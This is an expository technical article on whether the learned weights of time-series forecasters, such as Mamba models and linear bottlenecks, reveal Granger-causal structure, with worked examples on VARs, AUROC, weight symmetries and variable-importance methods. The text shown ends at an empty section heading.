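# Do a forecaster's learned weights reveal causal structure?

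## Forecasting, Granger causality and causal graphs

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as monthly sea temperatures or daily share prices. A forecaster is a model trained to predict the next values of several time series from their past values. Causal discovery instead produces a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from series j to series i when changing j, with the other variables held fixed, would change i. Forecasters are easy to train because any recorded series already contains the values to be predicted. Causal graphs are harder to obtain. The surest way to establish an arrow is to intervene in the system and observe the result, but *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* (Runge, Bathiany and colleagues, 2019) points out that real experiments are rarely feasible for systems like the Earth's climate.

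A forecaster of ten series has to learn which of them help to predict which, and it stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If those weights revealed causal structure, every trained forecaster would also be a causal discovery tool. Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) call this hope "causal discovery as a byproduct of prediction" in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*. They studied the product of the output and input weights in a Mamba model, a neural network that carries a running summary of the past forward from step to step. After five rounds of controls, they concluded that this product is not a useful causal discovery method, although it had seemed to match the true graph on simulated data. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, are much more favourable about transformers,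 the architecture behind most language models, but they use the model's gradients (how far a prediction moves when an input moves) rather than its weights.

Behind both papers stands an older idea, that improved prediction can itself serve as a test for causation.

### Next-step prediction and the vector autoregression

At each time t, the forecaster receives past values of all the series and predicts x_i(t), the value of each series i. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average squared error. The prediction that minimises this error is the mean of x_i(t) given the past, so an ideal forecaster responds only to inputs that shift that mean. If one series made another more volatile without changing its mean, using the first series to predict the second would not reduce the error.

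A lag is the number of time steps between an input value and the value predicted, so x_j(t−2) enters the prediction of x_i(t) at lag 2. The simplest model with lags is the vector autoregression, or VAR, in which each series is a weighted sum of past values of all the series plus noise:

x_i(t) = Σ_k Σ_j A_ij^(k) x_j(t−k) + e_i(t)

Here k runs over the lags from 1 to some maximum, and j runs over all the series, including i. The coefficient A_ij^(k) is the weight of series j, k steps back, in the equation for series i. The affected series comes first in the subscript and the influencing series second, the reverse of the usual convention for graphs. The last term, e_i(t), is noise with mean zero that is unpredictable from the past.

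### Granger's definition

Clive Granger was a British econometrician who later shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for other work on time series. According to the memoir *Clive Granger* (Hendry and Teräsvirta, 2013), he came to his idea of causality while thinking about the cross-spectrum, which describes how two series move together at each frequency, and after studying a paper by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Earlier econometric work on causality mostly concerned systems of simultaneous equations. Granger based his idea on the order of time and assumed that the future cannot cause the past.

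The definition that Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed compares two prediction errors. Let U be all the information in the universe up to time t−1, and let U−Y be the same information with series Y taken out. Write σ²(X|U) for the variance of the error that the best least-squares prediction of X makes when it draws on U. Then Y causes X if

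σ²(X|U) < σ²(X|U−Y)

that is, if leaving out Y makes the best prediction of X worse. Granger admitted that nobody has U, and replaced it with a chosen set D of relevant series. This made causality relative to D, and he warned that a relevant series missing from D could produce "spurious causality". The full name he gave to what remained was "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". The long name did not catch on, which is a pity, since every qualifier in it marks a place where a reading of the results can go wrong.

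When D holds only two series, X and Y, the two-series test compares predicting X from its own past with predicting X from the pasts of both. Many later accounts treat this test as the original definition. For example, *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) presents the version with all observed series as a later extension. That is a little unfair to Granger, whose general definition already conditioned on everything relevant, although he worked out the theory mainly for pairs. The full test checks whether the past of j improves the prediction of i beyond what the pasts of all the other observed series allow. From here on, "Granger causality" without qualification refers to the full test.

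Under the full test, series j fails to Granger-cause series i in a VAR exactly when A_ij^(k) = 0 at every lag k, as Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018) state in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*. Since the past cannot predict e_i(t), the best prediction of x_i(t) from all the pasts is the weighted sum, and its error is e_i(t). If every A_ij^(k) is zero, series j does not occur in the sum, so removing its past does not increase the error. If some A_ij^(k) is not zero, a predictor without access to series j has to estimate the missing terms from the other series. It cannot do this perfectly as long as series j has noise of its own, so its error is larger. Kinnear and Mazumdar (2019), in *Graph Topological Aspects of Granger Causal Network Learning*, prove the equivalence for stationary series (series whose statistical behaviour does not drift over time), provided that each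 series has its own noise and these noises are uncorrelated with one another.

### A chain of three series

The difference between the two tests shows up in the smallest system that has room for an indirect influence. Take three series in a chain, 1 → 2 → 3, with a single lag and these equations:

x_1(t) = 0.5 x_1(t−1) + e_1(t)

x_2(t) = 0.5 x_2(t−1) + 0.8 x_1(t−1) + e_2(t)

x_3(t) = 0.5 x_3(t−1) + 0.8 x_2(t−1) + e_3(t)

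So A_11 = A_22 = A_33 = 0.5, A_21 = A_32 = 0.8, and every other entry is zero. Let the three noises be independent, each with variance 1. The entry A_31 is zero, so by the argument above series 1 does not Granger-cause series 3.

Now hide series 2 and look at the other two. Substituting the second equation into the third to eliminate x_2 gives

x_3(t) = x_3(t−1) − 0.25 x_3(t−2) + 0.64 x_1(t−2) + u(t)

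where u(t) = e_3(t) − 0.5 e_3(t−1) + 0.8 e_2(t−1) contains no trace of series 1. The coefficient 0.64 is 0.8 × 0.8, the strength of the two links multiplied together, and it sits at lag 2 because the influence needs two steps to arrive. The past of series 3 cannot stand in for this term, since it is only a blurred record of what series 1 did earlier. The two-series test therefore finds that series 1 helps, and reports an edge from 1 to 3.

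The table gives the error variance of the best prediction in each case, calculated exactly from the equations. Finite data would yield only estimates of these numbers.

| Candidate edge | Target's own past | Own past plus candidate's | All pasts except candidate's | All pasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 → 3 | 2.41 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 1 → 3 | 2.41 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

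The two-series test compares the first two columns of numbers, and the full test compares the last two. For 1 → 3, the variance drops by about 27 per cent in the two-series test but does not drop in the full test, because series 1 adds nothing once the past of series 2 is available. The three backward edges show no drop in either test. Ding, Chen and Bressler, in *Granger Causality*, measure the strength of an edge as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two variances. The two-series strength of 1 → 3 is ln(2.41/1.75), or 0.32, and the full strength is ln(1.00/1.00), or 0.

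The two-series answer reflects real causation, since pushing series 1 upwards would make series 3 rise two steps later. But a direct arrow from series 1 to series 3 is wrong in a graph that also contains series 2. Kinnear and Mazumdar prove that, in their setting, a two-series edge from j to i guarantees that either j is an ancestor of i, meaning that a path of arrows leads from j to i, or some third series feeds into both.

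Those two possibilities can look identical in two-series tests. In *Frequency decomposition of conditional Granger causality*, Chen, Bressler and Ding simulated a chain much like the one above and a system in which x drives y after one step and z after two, with no link between y and z. They generated 500 runs of 100 points from each system and tested every pair of series. The tests found the same three edges in both systems, x → y, y → z and x → z, although each system has only two real ones. Two-series tests also find false edges in real data. Runge and colleagues applied them to surface pressure in the West Pacific and air temperature in the Central and East Pacific, where a chain of influence is known from physics to run westward along the trade winds. The tests connected every region with every other. PCMCI, a causal discovery method that uses conditional independence tests to remove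 candidate edges, came much closer to the known circulation.

Two-series tests can also miss an edge that exists. In an example from Kinnear and Mazumdar, series 1 acts on series 3 directly at lag 2 with strength a, and also through series 2 with strength −a. The two effects cancel, so adding the past of series 1 doesn't improve a prediction of series 3 from series 3's own past, and the two-series test misses the edge. The full test finds it because the model includes series 2, so the direct coefficient a is no longer cancelled by the indirect effect.

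The full test's result still depends on which series were recorded. If nobody had recorded series 2 of the chain, the full test would be the same as the two-series test and would find the same spurious edge. Hendry and Teräsvirta note that such causal inferences are not necessarily robust, because adding variables can reverse conclusions about which series Granger-cause which.

### From weights to causes in three claims

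Someone who concludes from a large weight that one series causes another is making three claims, usually without separating them: that the weights show what the model uses, that what the model uses is what helps prediction, and that what helps prediction is a cause. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one can be false while the other two are true.

The claim that the weights show what the model uses concerns only the model's arithmetic, and it can fail in a network with several layers. Tank and colleagues observe that an input has no effect if all the weights leading out of it are zero, but an input with sizeable weights can also have no effect if its contributions cancel exactly in later layers. They add a penalty during training that pushes the weights of useless inputs to zero. A network trained only for prediction has no such penalty. The weight product, which multiplies the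 output weights by the input weights, is one attempt to account for the effect of later layers.

Whether a model uses the inputs that help prediction depends on how well it was trained. Adding an input to a least-squares fit can never raise the error on the data used for fitting, so with finite data even a useless series will normally get a small weight. Kinnear and Mazumdar remark that if low error were the only goal, a graph with every possible edge would be satisfactory. A fair check needs data not used for fitting. Granger seems to have meant his test to compare real forecasts on such data, and Hendry and Teräsvirta report his disappointment that people mostly ran it on the same data they had fitted. A model can also neglect inputs that would have helped, so the weights of a poor forecaster are weak evidence about what a good one would need. In one grid of simulations by Lade and colleagues,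 the model whose weights they were examining predicted worse in all 48 settings than Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients exactly to zero.

Improving the model cannot establish that a series which helps prediction is also a cause. Suppose x drives y after one step and z after two, but x is missing from the records. The past of y then helps predict z, so a perfect forecaster will use it and a perfect readout of the weights will show this, even though changing y would not affect z. Prediction can also miss a real cause. Granger conceded that, under his definition, a series which its own past predicts exactly, such as one that rises by a fixed amount at each step, can have no other cause, whatever actually drives it, because there is no error left for a second series to reduce. Wang and colleagues prove that prediction does identify the causal graph under certain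 assumptions, including that no hidden influence creates false dependence between series.

An experiment that compares weights with a known causal graph tests all three claims together. Success is evidence for all three, at least for similar systems. Failure is harder to interpret, because the score alone does not show which claims failed.

### Scoring a readout with AUROC

Such experiments need a way to grade a readout, which is any rule that turns a trained model into a table of scores, one for each possible edge. Turning these scores into a graph requires a threshold above which an edge counts as present, and a method can look good or bad depending on the threshold. Most work on this question avoids choosing one by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen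 non-edge, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

For example, the three series in the chain have six possible edges, excluding the influence of each series on itself. Two are real (1 → 2 and 2 → 3) and four are not, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 comparisons between a true edge and a non-edge. With the two-series strengths as scores, 2 → 3 gets 0.88, 1 → 2 gets 0.56, the spurious 1 → 3 gets 0.32, and the three backward edges get 0. Both true edges score higher than all four non-edges, so the AUROC is 8/8 = 1. If noise in a short recording raised the score of 1 → 3 to 0.60, the true edge 1 → 2 would score lower than that non-edge, and the AUROC would fall to 7/8, or 0.875.

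The test with the perfect AUROC also produced a false edge. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a readout can assign a clearly positive strength to an edge that does not exist and still get a perfect AUROC, provided every real edge scores higher. A threshold between 0.32 and 0.56 would recover the right graph here, but choosing it would require already knowing the graph.

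Lade and colleagues tested several methods on ten series from Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere whose equations determine the true graph. The weight product of the Mamba model averaged an AUROC of 0.722 over five training runs. That is well above chance, but it still ranked a non-edge above a true edge in more than a quarter of comparisons. PCMCI scored 0.986 on the same data.

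## Computing a graph from the weights

The readout that scored 0.722 on Lorenz-96 takes only a few lines of code. It applies to a bottleneck, a model that maps K input series to d hidden units and back to K predictions. The number d is the width of the bottleneck. An input matrix W_in, with d rows and K columns, turns the latest values of the series into hidden values, and an output matrix W_out, with K rows and d columns, turns the hidden values into predictions. A linear bottleneck does nothing else, so apart from a constant its prediction is

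x̂(t) = W_out W_in x(t−1)

A Mamba model has further layers between the two matrices, which the readout ignores.

### The procedure

1. Standardise each series: subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Train the model to minimise the squared error of its next-step predictions. Nothing in this objective refers to causes.
3. Multiply the two matrices and take the absolute value of every entry, S = |W_out W_in|. The result, the weight product, has K rows and K columns, and S_ij is the score of the edge j → i.
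4. Set the diagonal to zero.
5. Normalise the scores, for instance by dividing them all by the largest.
6. Keep the edges whose scores exceed a threshold.

Steps 2 to 6 follow Lade and colleagues, who do not mention standardising the series or say which normalisation or threshold they used. Anyone repeating the calculation has to make these choices themselves, and each one can change the graph.

Suppose a linear bottleneck with three hidden units has learned the chain 1 → 2 → 3 perfectly, with the variables in their original units. The product W_out W_in equals the coefficient matrix A, with 0.5 along the diagonal and 0.8 for the two real links. Dropping the diagonal leaves two scores of 0.8 and four of zero, so any threshold between zero and 0.8 gives the right graph. Real training leaves no exact zeros, so the last three steps need more care.

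The diagonal is removed because the graph is about influences between series, and a series usually predicts itself better than any other series can. Tank, Covert and colleagues (2017), in *An Interpretable and Sparse Neural Network Model for Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery*, simulated Lorenz-96 in steps of 0.01 time units. Over one such step, a series keeps nearly all of its previous value, while the others affect it only through a rate of change multiplied by 0.01. If the diagonal were kept, dividing by the largest entry would shrink all the real edges towards zero.

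Dividing the whole table by one number doesn't change the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect AUROC, but dividing each row by its own largest entry can. Series 1 of the chain has no causes among the other series, so its row holds only estimation noise, say 0.02 and 0.01. Row-wise division turns these into 1 and 0.5, so a spurious edge into series 1 ties with the strongest real edges. Tank and colleagues used row-wise division to draw a graph of human motion-capture data, then dropped edges of 0.01 or less. The risk was smaller for them because their training method sets many weights to exactly zero.

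A model that receives several past values at once has one input matrix per lag, W_in^(τ), and a single output matrix. The readout then gives one table per lag:

S^(τ) = |W_out W_in^(τ)|

The entry S_31^(2), for example, scores the influence of series 1 on series 3 two steps later. With ten series and a maximum lag of 8, as in some of the simulations by Lade and colleagues, there are 90 × 8 = 720 scores. They evaluate these scores with a "flat-lag AUROC", which presumably pools the lags into one ranking. A single score per pair of series requires combining the lags, and adding the signed entries is a bad way to do this because they can cancel. If series i responds to the latest change in series j, the coefficients might be 0.5 at lag 1 and −0.5 at lag 2, which add up to zero. Using the largest absolute entry or the square root of the sum of squares avoids this.

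### Why the product and not one layer

It would be simpler to look only at W_in and to treat large weights out of series j as a sign that j matters. But the separate layers of a bottleneck are partly arbitrary. Take any invertible d × d matrix R, and replace W_in by R W_in and W_out by W_out R⁻¹. Then

(W_out R⁻¹)(R W_in) = W_out W_in

so both layers change while every prediction stays the same. The training error is identical for the two models, and which of them emerges depends on the random starting weights and the details of the optimiser. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey of changes to a network's weights that leave its output alone, takes the two-layer linear network as its opening example.

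In the chain, one perfect forecaster has the identity matrix as W_in and A as W_out. If R multiplies the first hidden unit by 10, the input weight of series 1 rises from 1 to 10, and the first column of W_out falls from (0.5, 0.8, 0) to (0.05, 0.08, 0). Series 1 now appears ten times as influential as the others in W_in, while the link 1 → 2 appears ten times weaker than the link 2 → 3 in W_out. The product W_out W_in gives 0.8 for both links before and after the rescaling.

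A nonlinear activation function between the layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, removes most of this freedom. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes two changes that don't affect the predictions of a network with one layer of ReLU units. One can reorder the hidden units, or multiply a unit's incoming weights and any bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither change affects W_out W_in, because each of its entries is a sum over hidden units of outgoing weight times incoming weight.

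Extra layers between W_in and W_out bring the problem back. Suppose the middle of the network is a linear map M, so that the prediction is W_out M W_in x(t−1). Replacing W_in by R W_in and M by M R⁻¹ does not change the predictions, but the weight product becomes |W_out R W_in|, which can be quite different. Two models can therefore make identical forecasts but yield different graphs. Many modern networks have shortcut connections that carry hidden values past the middle layers. These connections restrict the choice of R, but they do not make W_out W_in equal to the whole computation. The argument for reading the product as a graph is therefore much weaker for a Mamba model than for the linear bottleneck.

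### Units and standardisation

Rescaling the hidden units leaves the product alone, but rescaling the series themselves does not. Write M for the product W_out W_in of a linear bottleneck, and change the units so that each series i becomes x_i′ = c_i x_i. The old forecast of series i was the sum over j of M_ij x_j(t−1). The same forecast in the new units is

x̂_i′(t) = c_i Σ_j M_ij x_j(t−1) = Σ_j (c_i / c_j) M_ij x_j′(t−1)

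so each score S_ij is multiplied by c_i / c_j, the ratio of the scale of the affected series to that of the influencing one.

Changing a series' units can change the graph. Suppose series 3 of the chain is an air pressure in hectopascals, and an imperfect forecaster gives 0.8 to each real edge and 0.02 to each of the four non-edges, for an AUROC of 1. Converting the pressure to pascals multiplies its values by 100, so scores for edges into series 3 are multiplied by 100 and scores for edges out of it are divided by 100. The spurious edge 1 → 3 now scores 2, above the real edge 1 → 2 at 0.8. The AUROC drops to 7/8, although the forecasts have not changed.

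The units of measurement also affect what the model learns. Expressing pressure in pascals instead of hectopascals makes its squared error 10,000 times larger. A model with a narrow bottleneck, trained to minimise the total error over all series, will therefore use its few hidden units mainly to predict the series with the largest numbers.

Standardising removes both effects. In a linear bottleneck, S_ij becomes the number of standard deviations by which the forecast of series i moves when series j moves by one of its own. The standard deviation is still a choice of unit, and it affects the scores because it depends on everything that drives the series. The three series of the chain have standard deviations of 1.15, 1.80 and 2.61, so the two equal coefficients of 0.8 become 0.51 for 1 → 2 and 0.55 for 2 → 3. (Variance often grows along the causal order in simulated data, and some methods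 score well on benchmarks by exploiting this.) Zeros stay at zero in any unit, so the choice would not matter for a perfect forecaster, but it can change the ranking of the small nonzero scores that real forecasters produce.

### Absolute values and cancellation

The weight product takes absolute values after multiplying, so positive and negative contributions through different hidden units can cancel. Taking absolute values first, as in |W_out| |W_in|, prevents this. The table compares the two rules on small networks with one input x, two hidden units and one output.

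| Hidden units | Input weights | Output weights | Prediction | Absolute value after | Absolute values before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Linear | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | \|x\| | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | x | 2 | 2 |

For linear units, the weight product gives the correct edges. With input weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, −1), the prediction is x − x, which does not depend on x, and the product is 0. Taking absolute values before multiplying gives 2, a spurious edge. It also gives different answers for the same model, since the two linear networks in the table differ only in the choice of R.

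With ReLU units, the weight product can miss a real dependence. The network with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1) computes relu(x) + relu(−x), which is |x|. Its prediction depends on x, but its weight product is 1 − 1 = 0. The two hidden units are never active at the same time, so their contributions never cancel in a prediction. They cancel in the weight product only because it adds them as though both units were active.

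More hidden units would not help. In a network with one layer of ReLU units, only units with positive input weights are active when x is very large and positive, and only those with negative input weights are active when x is very large and negative. The weight product, which is the sum of outgoing times incoming weights, therefore equals the slope of the prediction at the far right plus its slope at the far left. For |x| these slopes are 1 and −1, so every such network that computes |x| exactly has a weight product of 0. For a network that passes x through unchanged, both slopes are 1, so the last row of the table gives 2 when the true slope is 1. The readout in effect describes the model at extreme values, where there is little or no data.

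Such a case could easily arise in a time series. Suppose x_i(t) is |x_j(t−1)| plus noise, and series j is symmetric around zero. The past of j helps predict i, and a good ReLU forecaster will use it, but the weight product may well miss the edge. A linear bottleneck would miss it too, for a different reason: x_j and |x_j| are uncorrelated, so the best linear coefficient is zero. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025) uses the gradient of each prediction with respect to each past input instead of the weights.

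Taking absolute values before multiplying the weight matrices errs on the side of too many edges. For a ReLU network, |W_out| |W_in| is an upper limit on how steeply a prediction can respond to an input, since only some of the units are active at any moment and some of their contributions may cancel. A score of zero therefore guarantees that the input has no effect, but an input with a positive score may also have none.

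### Garson's algorithm and connection weights

Ecologists and hydrologists were debating the use of absolute values in measuring input importance from a network's weights long before anyone tried to read a causal graph from a Mamba model. In 1991, G. D. Garson proposed a way to measure how important each input is to a network with one hidden layer and one output. For each hidden unit, his method multiplies the weight from each input by the unit's weight to the output, takes absolute values, and divides by their total over all inputs to get each input's share of that unit. It then adds up each input's shares over all the hidden units and scales the results so that they sum to 1.

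In the formulas for Garson's algorithm that Kingston, Maier and Lambert give in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, the output weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each share, so it cancels. Suppose input 1 feeds only hidden unit A and input 2 feeds only hidden unit B, each with weight 1, and the output weights are 5 for A and 0.01 for B. Each input is the only one feeding its unit, so both get an importance of 50 per cent, although input 1 has 500 times the effect. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* lists the missing output weight among the drawbacks of the original algorithm. The equation in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* multiplies each share by the size of the output weight,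 which would give input 1 an importance of 99.8 per cent. Both versions are named after Garson, so a reported "Garson importance" is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

Kingston and colleagues also object to the absolute values in Garson's algorithm. If an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, its overall importance should shrink, but in Garson's algorithm it grows. They prefer Olden and Jackson's overall connection weight (2002), which adds the signed products over the hidden units. For a forecaster with a single output, this sum equals W_out W_in before the absolute value is taken, so the weight product is some two decades older than its use on Mamba. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes that in a two-layer network with linear activations, the model's linear coefficients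 directly show each input's contribution.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested the competing measures on simulated data in which they knew the true importance of every input. Ranking by connection weights had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, the most popular one in ecology, scored lowest. This is good evidence for keeping the signs of the weights but weaker evidence for reading graphs from them, because the study ranked the inputs of one response, and a graph readout has to rank edges into many different targets against one another.

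Kingston and colleagues came closer to that problem, since their network was a forecaster. They generated a single series from the equation

x(t) = 0.3 x(t−1) − 0.6 x(t−4) − 0.5 x(t−9) + ε(t)

and gave the network the last 15 values as inputs. To decide which connection weights were large enough to count, they shuffled the targets, retrained the network, recorded the new weights, and repeated this many times. An input passed if its connection weight exceeded 95 per cent of those from the shuffled data. They then removed the inputs and hidden units that failed and started again. This is a more principled threshold than a fixed number, although it costs a great many training runs.

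Only the three correct lags remained, with no hidden units, after four rounds with one training algorithm and seven with another. The better of the two networks had weights of 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56, close to the true values. But an earlier network from the same procedure, with all 15 inputs and two hidden units, had weights of about 3.5 on lags 12 and 13, which are not in the equation, while its largest weight on a correct lag was −1.34. The earlier network's error on the noisy data was 0.542, against 0.544 for the correct network, and plots of their forecasts almost coincided.

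Weights of 3.5 cannot be real slopes here, since coefficients of that size would throw the forecasts far off. Many nonlinear activation functions flatten out at extreme values, and the large weights may belong to units in that flat range, which pass on very little however large their weights are. The weights of two forecasters with practically the same accuracy differed entirely on which inputs mattered, so good forecasts are no reason to trust the weights. The documentation of NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistical language R, warns users not to compare connection weights between different models.

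### Path products

Taking absolute values first has found a use in causal discovery too. Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning*, presented GraN-DAG, a method for data without time order. It trains one network per variable, which predicts that variable from all the others. A path is a sequence of weights that leads from an input through the hidden layers to an output, and its path product is the product of the absolute weights along it. Adding up the path products for every input and output gives the matrix

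C = |W^(L+1)| … |W^(2)| |W^(1)|

where L is the number of hidden layers. If an entry of C is zero, every path between that input and that output contains a zero weight, and the output cannot depend on the input.

GraN-DAG needs this guarantee because it searches for a graph without loops. During training it enforces a constraint that holds only when the edges with positive scores form no loop. If real influences could cancel to zero, as they can in the weight product, a graph with a loop could satisfy the constraint. Forecasters don't need the constraint, because their edges run from past to future and two series may well influence each other.

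Small positive scores can still leave wrong edges in the graph. GraN-DAG permanently disconnects an input once its score falls below 0.0001. At the end, it regresses each variable on its supposed causes and discards those that fail a significance test. When Lachapelle and colleagues left out this final pruning, they got many more wrong edges, even with the loop constraint and threshold.

GraN-DAG also leaves each variable out of the inputs to its own network, so the diagonal of the adjacency matrix is zero before training. A forecaster cannot do the same, because without the past of series i as an input, another series could get an edge to i only because it correlates with that past.

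### One network per target

The neural Granger method of Tank and colleagues sets some input weights to zero during training. It, too, uses a separate network for each target series, and they give two reasons for avoiding a joint forecaster. In a joint network, all the targets share the hidden units, so setting the input weights of series j to zero would remove j from every prediction, and it is hard to find a condition on the weights that lets j influence one series but not another. A joint network also assumes that all the series depend on the same past lags of the others, but one may react after a single step and another after five.

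The weight product partly addresses the worry about sharing, since each entry S_ij refers to one pair of series and, in a linear bottleneck, is zero exactly when j has no effect on i. But ordinary training does not push these entries to zero. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) argues more hopefully that a joint model, trained to predict all the series together, may learn some Granger-causal structure, which must then be extracted.

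For each target i, Tank and colleagues minimise

Σ_t (x_i(t) − g_i(past))² + λ Σ_j ‖W_:j‖

Here g_i is the network for series i, and W_:j is the group of first-layer weights that leave series j, at every lag. The norm ‖W_:j‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After each ordinary training step of size γ, the method multiplies W_:j by 1 − λγ/‖W_:j‖, or by zero if that number is negative. With λγ = 0.01, a group with norm 0.05 shrinks to 0.04, and a group with norm 0.008 becomes zero. The graph has an edge from series j to series i if W_:j remains nonzero. A variant of the penalty penalizes long lags more heavily, so it selects the lags as well.

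If all the weights out of series j are zero, then series j is Granger non-causal in the fitted model. The converse can fail because nonzero weights can cancel, as in a linear network that computes x − x. Tank and colleagues argue that the penalty steers training away from such networks, and a scaling argument makes this exact. Multiplying all the weights out of series j by 0.9 has the same effect as replacing x_j with 0.9 x_j. If the prediction does not depend on x_j, this leaves the error unchanged and reduces the penalty. Shrinking weights that cancel therefore keeps improving the training objective until they reach zero.

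However, the size of a surviving group is a poor guide to the strength of an edge. In a ReLU network, shrinking all the input weights and enlarging the output weights to match lowers the penalty without changing any forecast, so the later layers need some constraint too. *Dagma-DCE* (2024) argues more generally that graphs based on first-layer weights may differ considerably from graphs based on derivatives. Units also matter, because a series recorded in large numbers needs only small weights and so receives little penalty.

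Tank and colleagues tested feedforward and recurrent versions of the method on Lorenz-96 with 20 series, sampled every 0.05 time units. The recurrent version carries a memory from step to step. A constant F in the Lorenz-96 equations controls how chaotic the system is. The researchers computed AUROC by varying λ and recording which edges disappeared, and averaged it over five sets of starting weights.

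| Version | F | 250 time points | 500 time points | 1,000 time points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 10 | 0.866 | 0.966 | 0.984 |
| Recurrent | 10 | 0.813 | 0.934 | 0.960 |
| Feedforward | 40 | 0.840 | 0.896 | 0.955 |
| Recurrent | 40 | 0.751 | 0.878 | 0.944 |

Longer series raised the scores in every row, with the largest gains where scores started lowest. The feedforward version improved similarly on linear VAR data with a single lag, from 0.916 with 250 points to 0.984 with 1,000.

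Training a separate network for each target is not enough to explain these scores. Tank and colleagues also trained one IMV-LSTM per target, a recurrent network with attention weights meant to show how much it relies on each input. With 1,000 points, ranking edges by those weights gave an AUROC of 0.855 at F = 10 and 0.690 at F = 40. The IMV-LSTM differs from their own network in more than the missing penalty, but the gap suggests that internal weights are much easier to interpret when training has pushed the useless ones to zero.

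The Mamba model's weight product scored 0.722 at F = 10 on ten series of 1,500 points, which should be an easier problem than 20 series of 1,000. But the two simulations may differ in other ways, and Lade and colleagues did not run the penalised networks on their data.

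## When the weight product measures Granger causality

The Mamba model's score on Lorenz-96 could be low because the weight product is a bad idea or because Mamba is the wrong model for it. The linear bottleneck helps to separate these explanations, because a short calculation gives its weight product after ideal training. If the series follow a VAR with one lag, the data are unlimited and the bottleneck is wide enough, the product equals the coefficient matrix A, whose off-diagonal zeros correspond exactly to the absent Granger-causal links.

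### The wide linear bottleneck

Write M for the product W_out W_in before taking absolute values, and suppose every series has mean zero. The forecast is M x(t−1), and training minimises the average of ‖x(t) − M x(t−1)‖². Only two tables of covariances matter for this error. Γ_0 contains the covariances between the series at the same moment, and Γ_1 contains the covariances between each series now and each series one step earlier:

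Γ_0 = E[x(t−1) x(t−1)ᵀ]

Γ_1 = E[x(t) x(t−1)ᵀ]

Setting the derivative of the error with respect to M to zero gives M Γ_0 = Γ_1, so

M = Γ_1 Γ_0⁻¹

The inverse exists as long as no series is an exact linear combination of the others. If the data follow x(t) = A x(t−1) + e(t), where the noise e(t) is uncorrelated with the past, then multiplying both sides by x(t−1)ᵀ and averaging removes the noise term and leaves Γ_1 = A Γ_0, so M = A.

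A bottleneck with d ≥ K can represent any such M. The first K hidden units can copy the inputs, with M in the matching columns of W_out. The same holds for several lags if a vector of all the past values replaces x(t−1). K hidden units are still enough because there are only K predictions.

Multiplying by Γ_0⁻¹ separates direct from indirect influence. In the chain 1 → 2 → 3, series 1 has a covariance of 0.76 with series 3 one step later, although A_31 is zero. This covariance arises because series 1 is correlated with the present values of series 2 and 3, which help determine the next value of series 3. The inverse removes this contribution, so M_31 is exactly zero.

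All this is ordinary least squares. *Causal Inference by Identification of Vector Autoregressive Processes with Hidden Components* (2014) uses the name "practical Granger causal analysis" for regressing the present on the past and interpreting the coefficients causally, and describes it as probably the most widely applied approach to causal inference from time series. Where the weight product is guaranteed to work, least squares gets it faster than training a network, because it needs only one matrix inversion. It also provides a standard error for each coefficient, which a trained bottleneck does not. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (Tan, Zanoria and colleagues, 2026) uses these standard errors to test every possible edge.

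If the data do not follow a one-lag VAR, a wide bottleneck still learns Γ_1 Γ_0⁻¹, but this is now only the best linear forecast from the latest values. Measurement noise is enough to cause trouble. Suppose the instruments add independent noise with covariance R to the true values. The noise increases Γ_0 to Γ_0 + R but leaves Γ_1 alone, and the product becomes

M = A Γ_0 (Γ_0 + R)⁻¹

Adding measurement noise of variance 1 to each series of the chain, in its original units, lowers the scores of the two real edges from 0.80 to 0.48 and 0.60. The absent edge 1 → 3 gets a score of 0.06, which more data won't remove.

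Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, ran Granger tests on a chain of five series with coefficients of 0.6 and 500 time points. The tests found every real edge when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, but only 38 per cent of them when it was 2. At the higher noise level, the regression coefficients on the real edges had shrunk to between 0.13 and 0.19. A separate simulation also produced false edges. Even with 200,000 points, a three-lag VAR fitted to noisy measurements had 50 directed coefficients, while the underlying system had nine.

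### Narrow bottlenecks and reduced-rank regression

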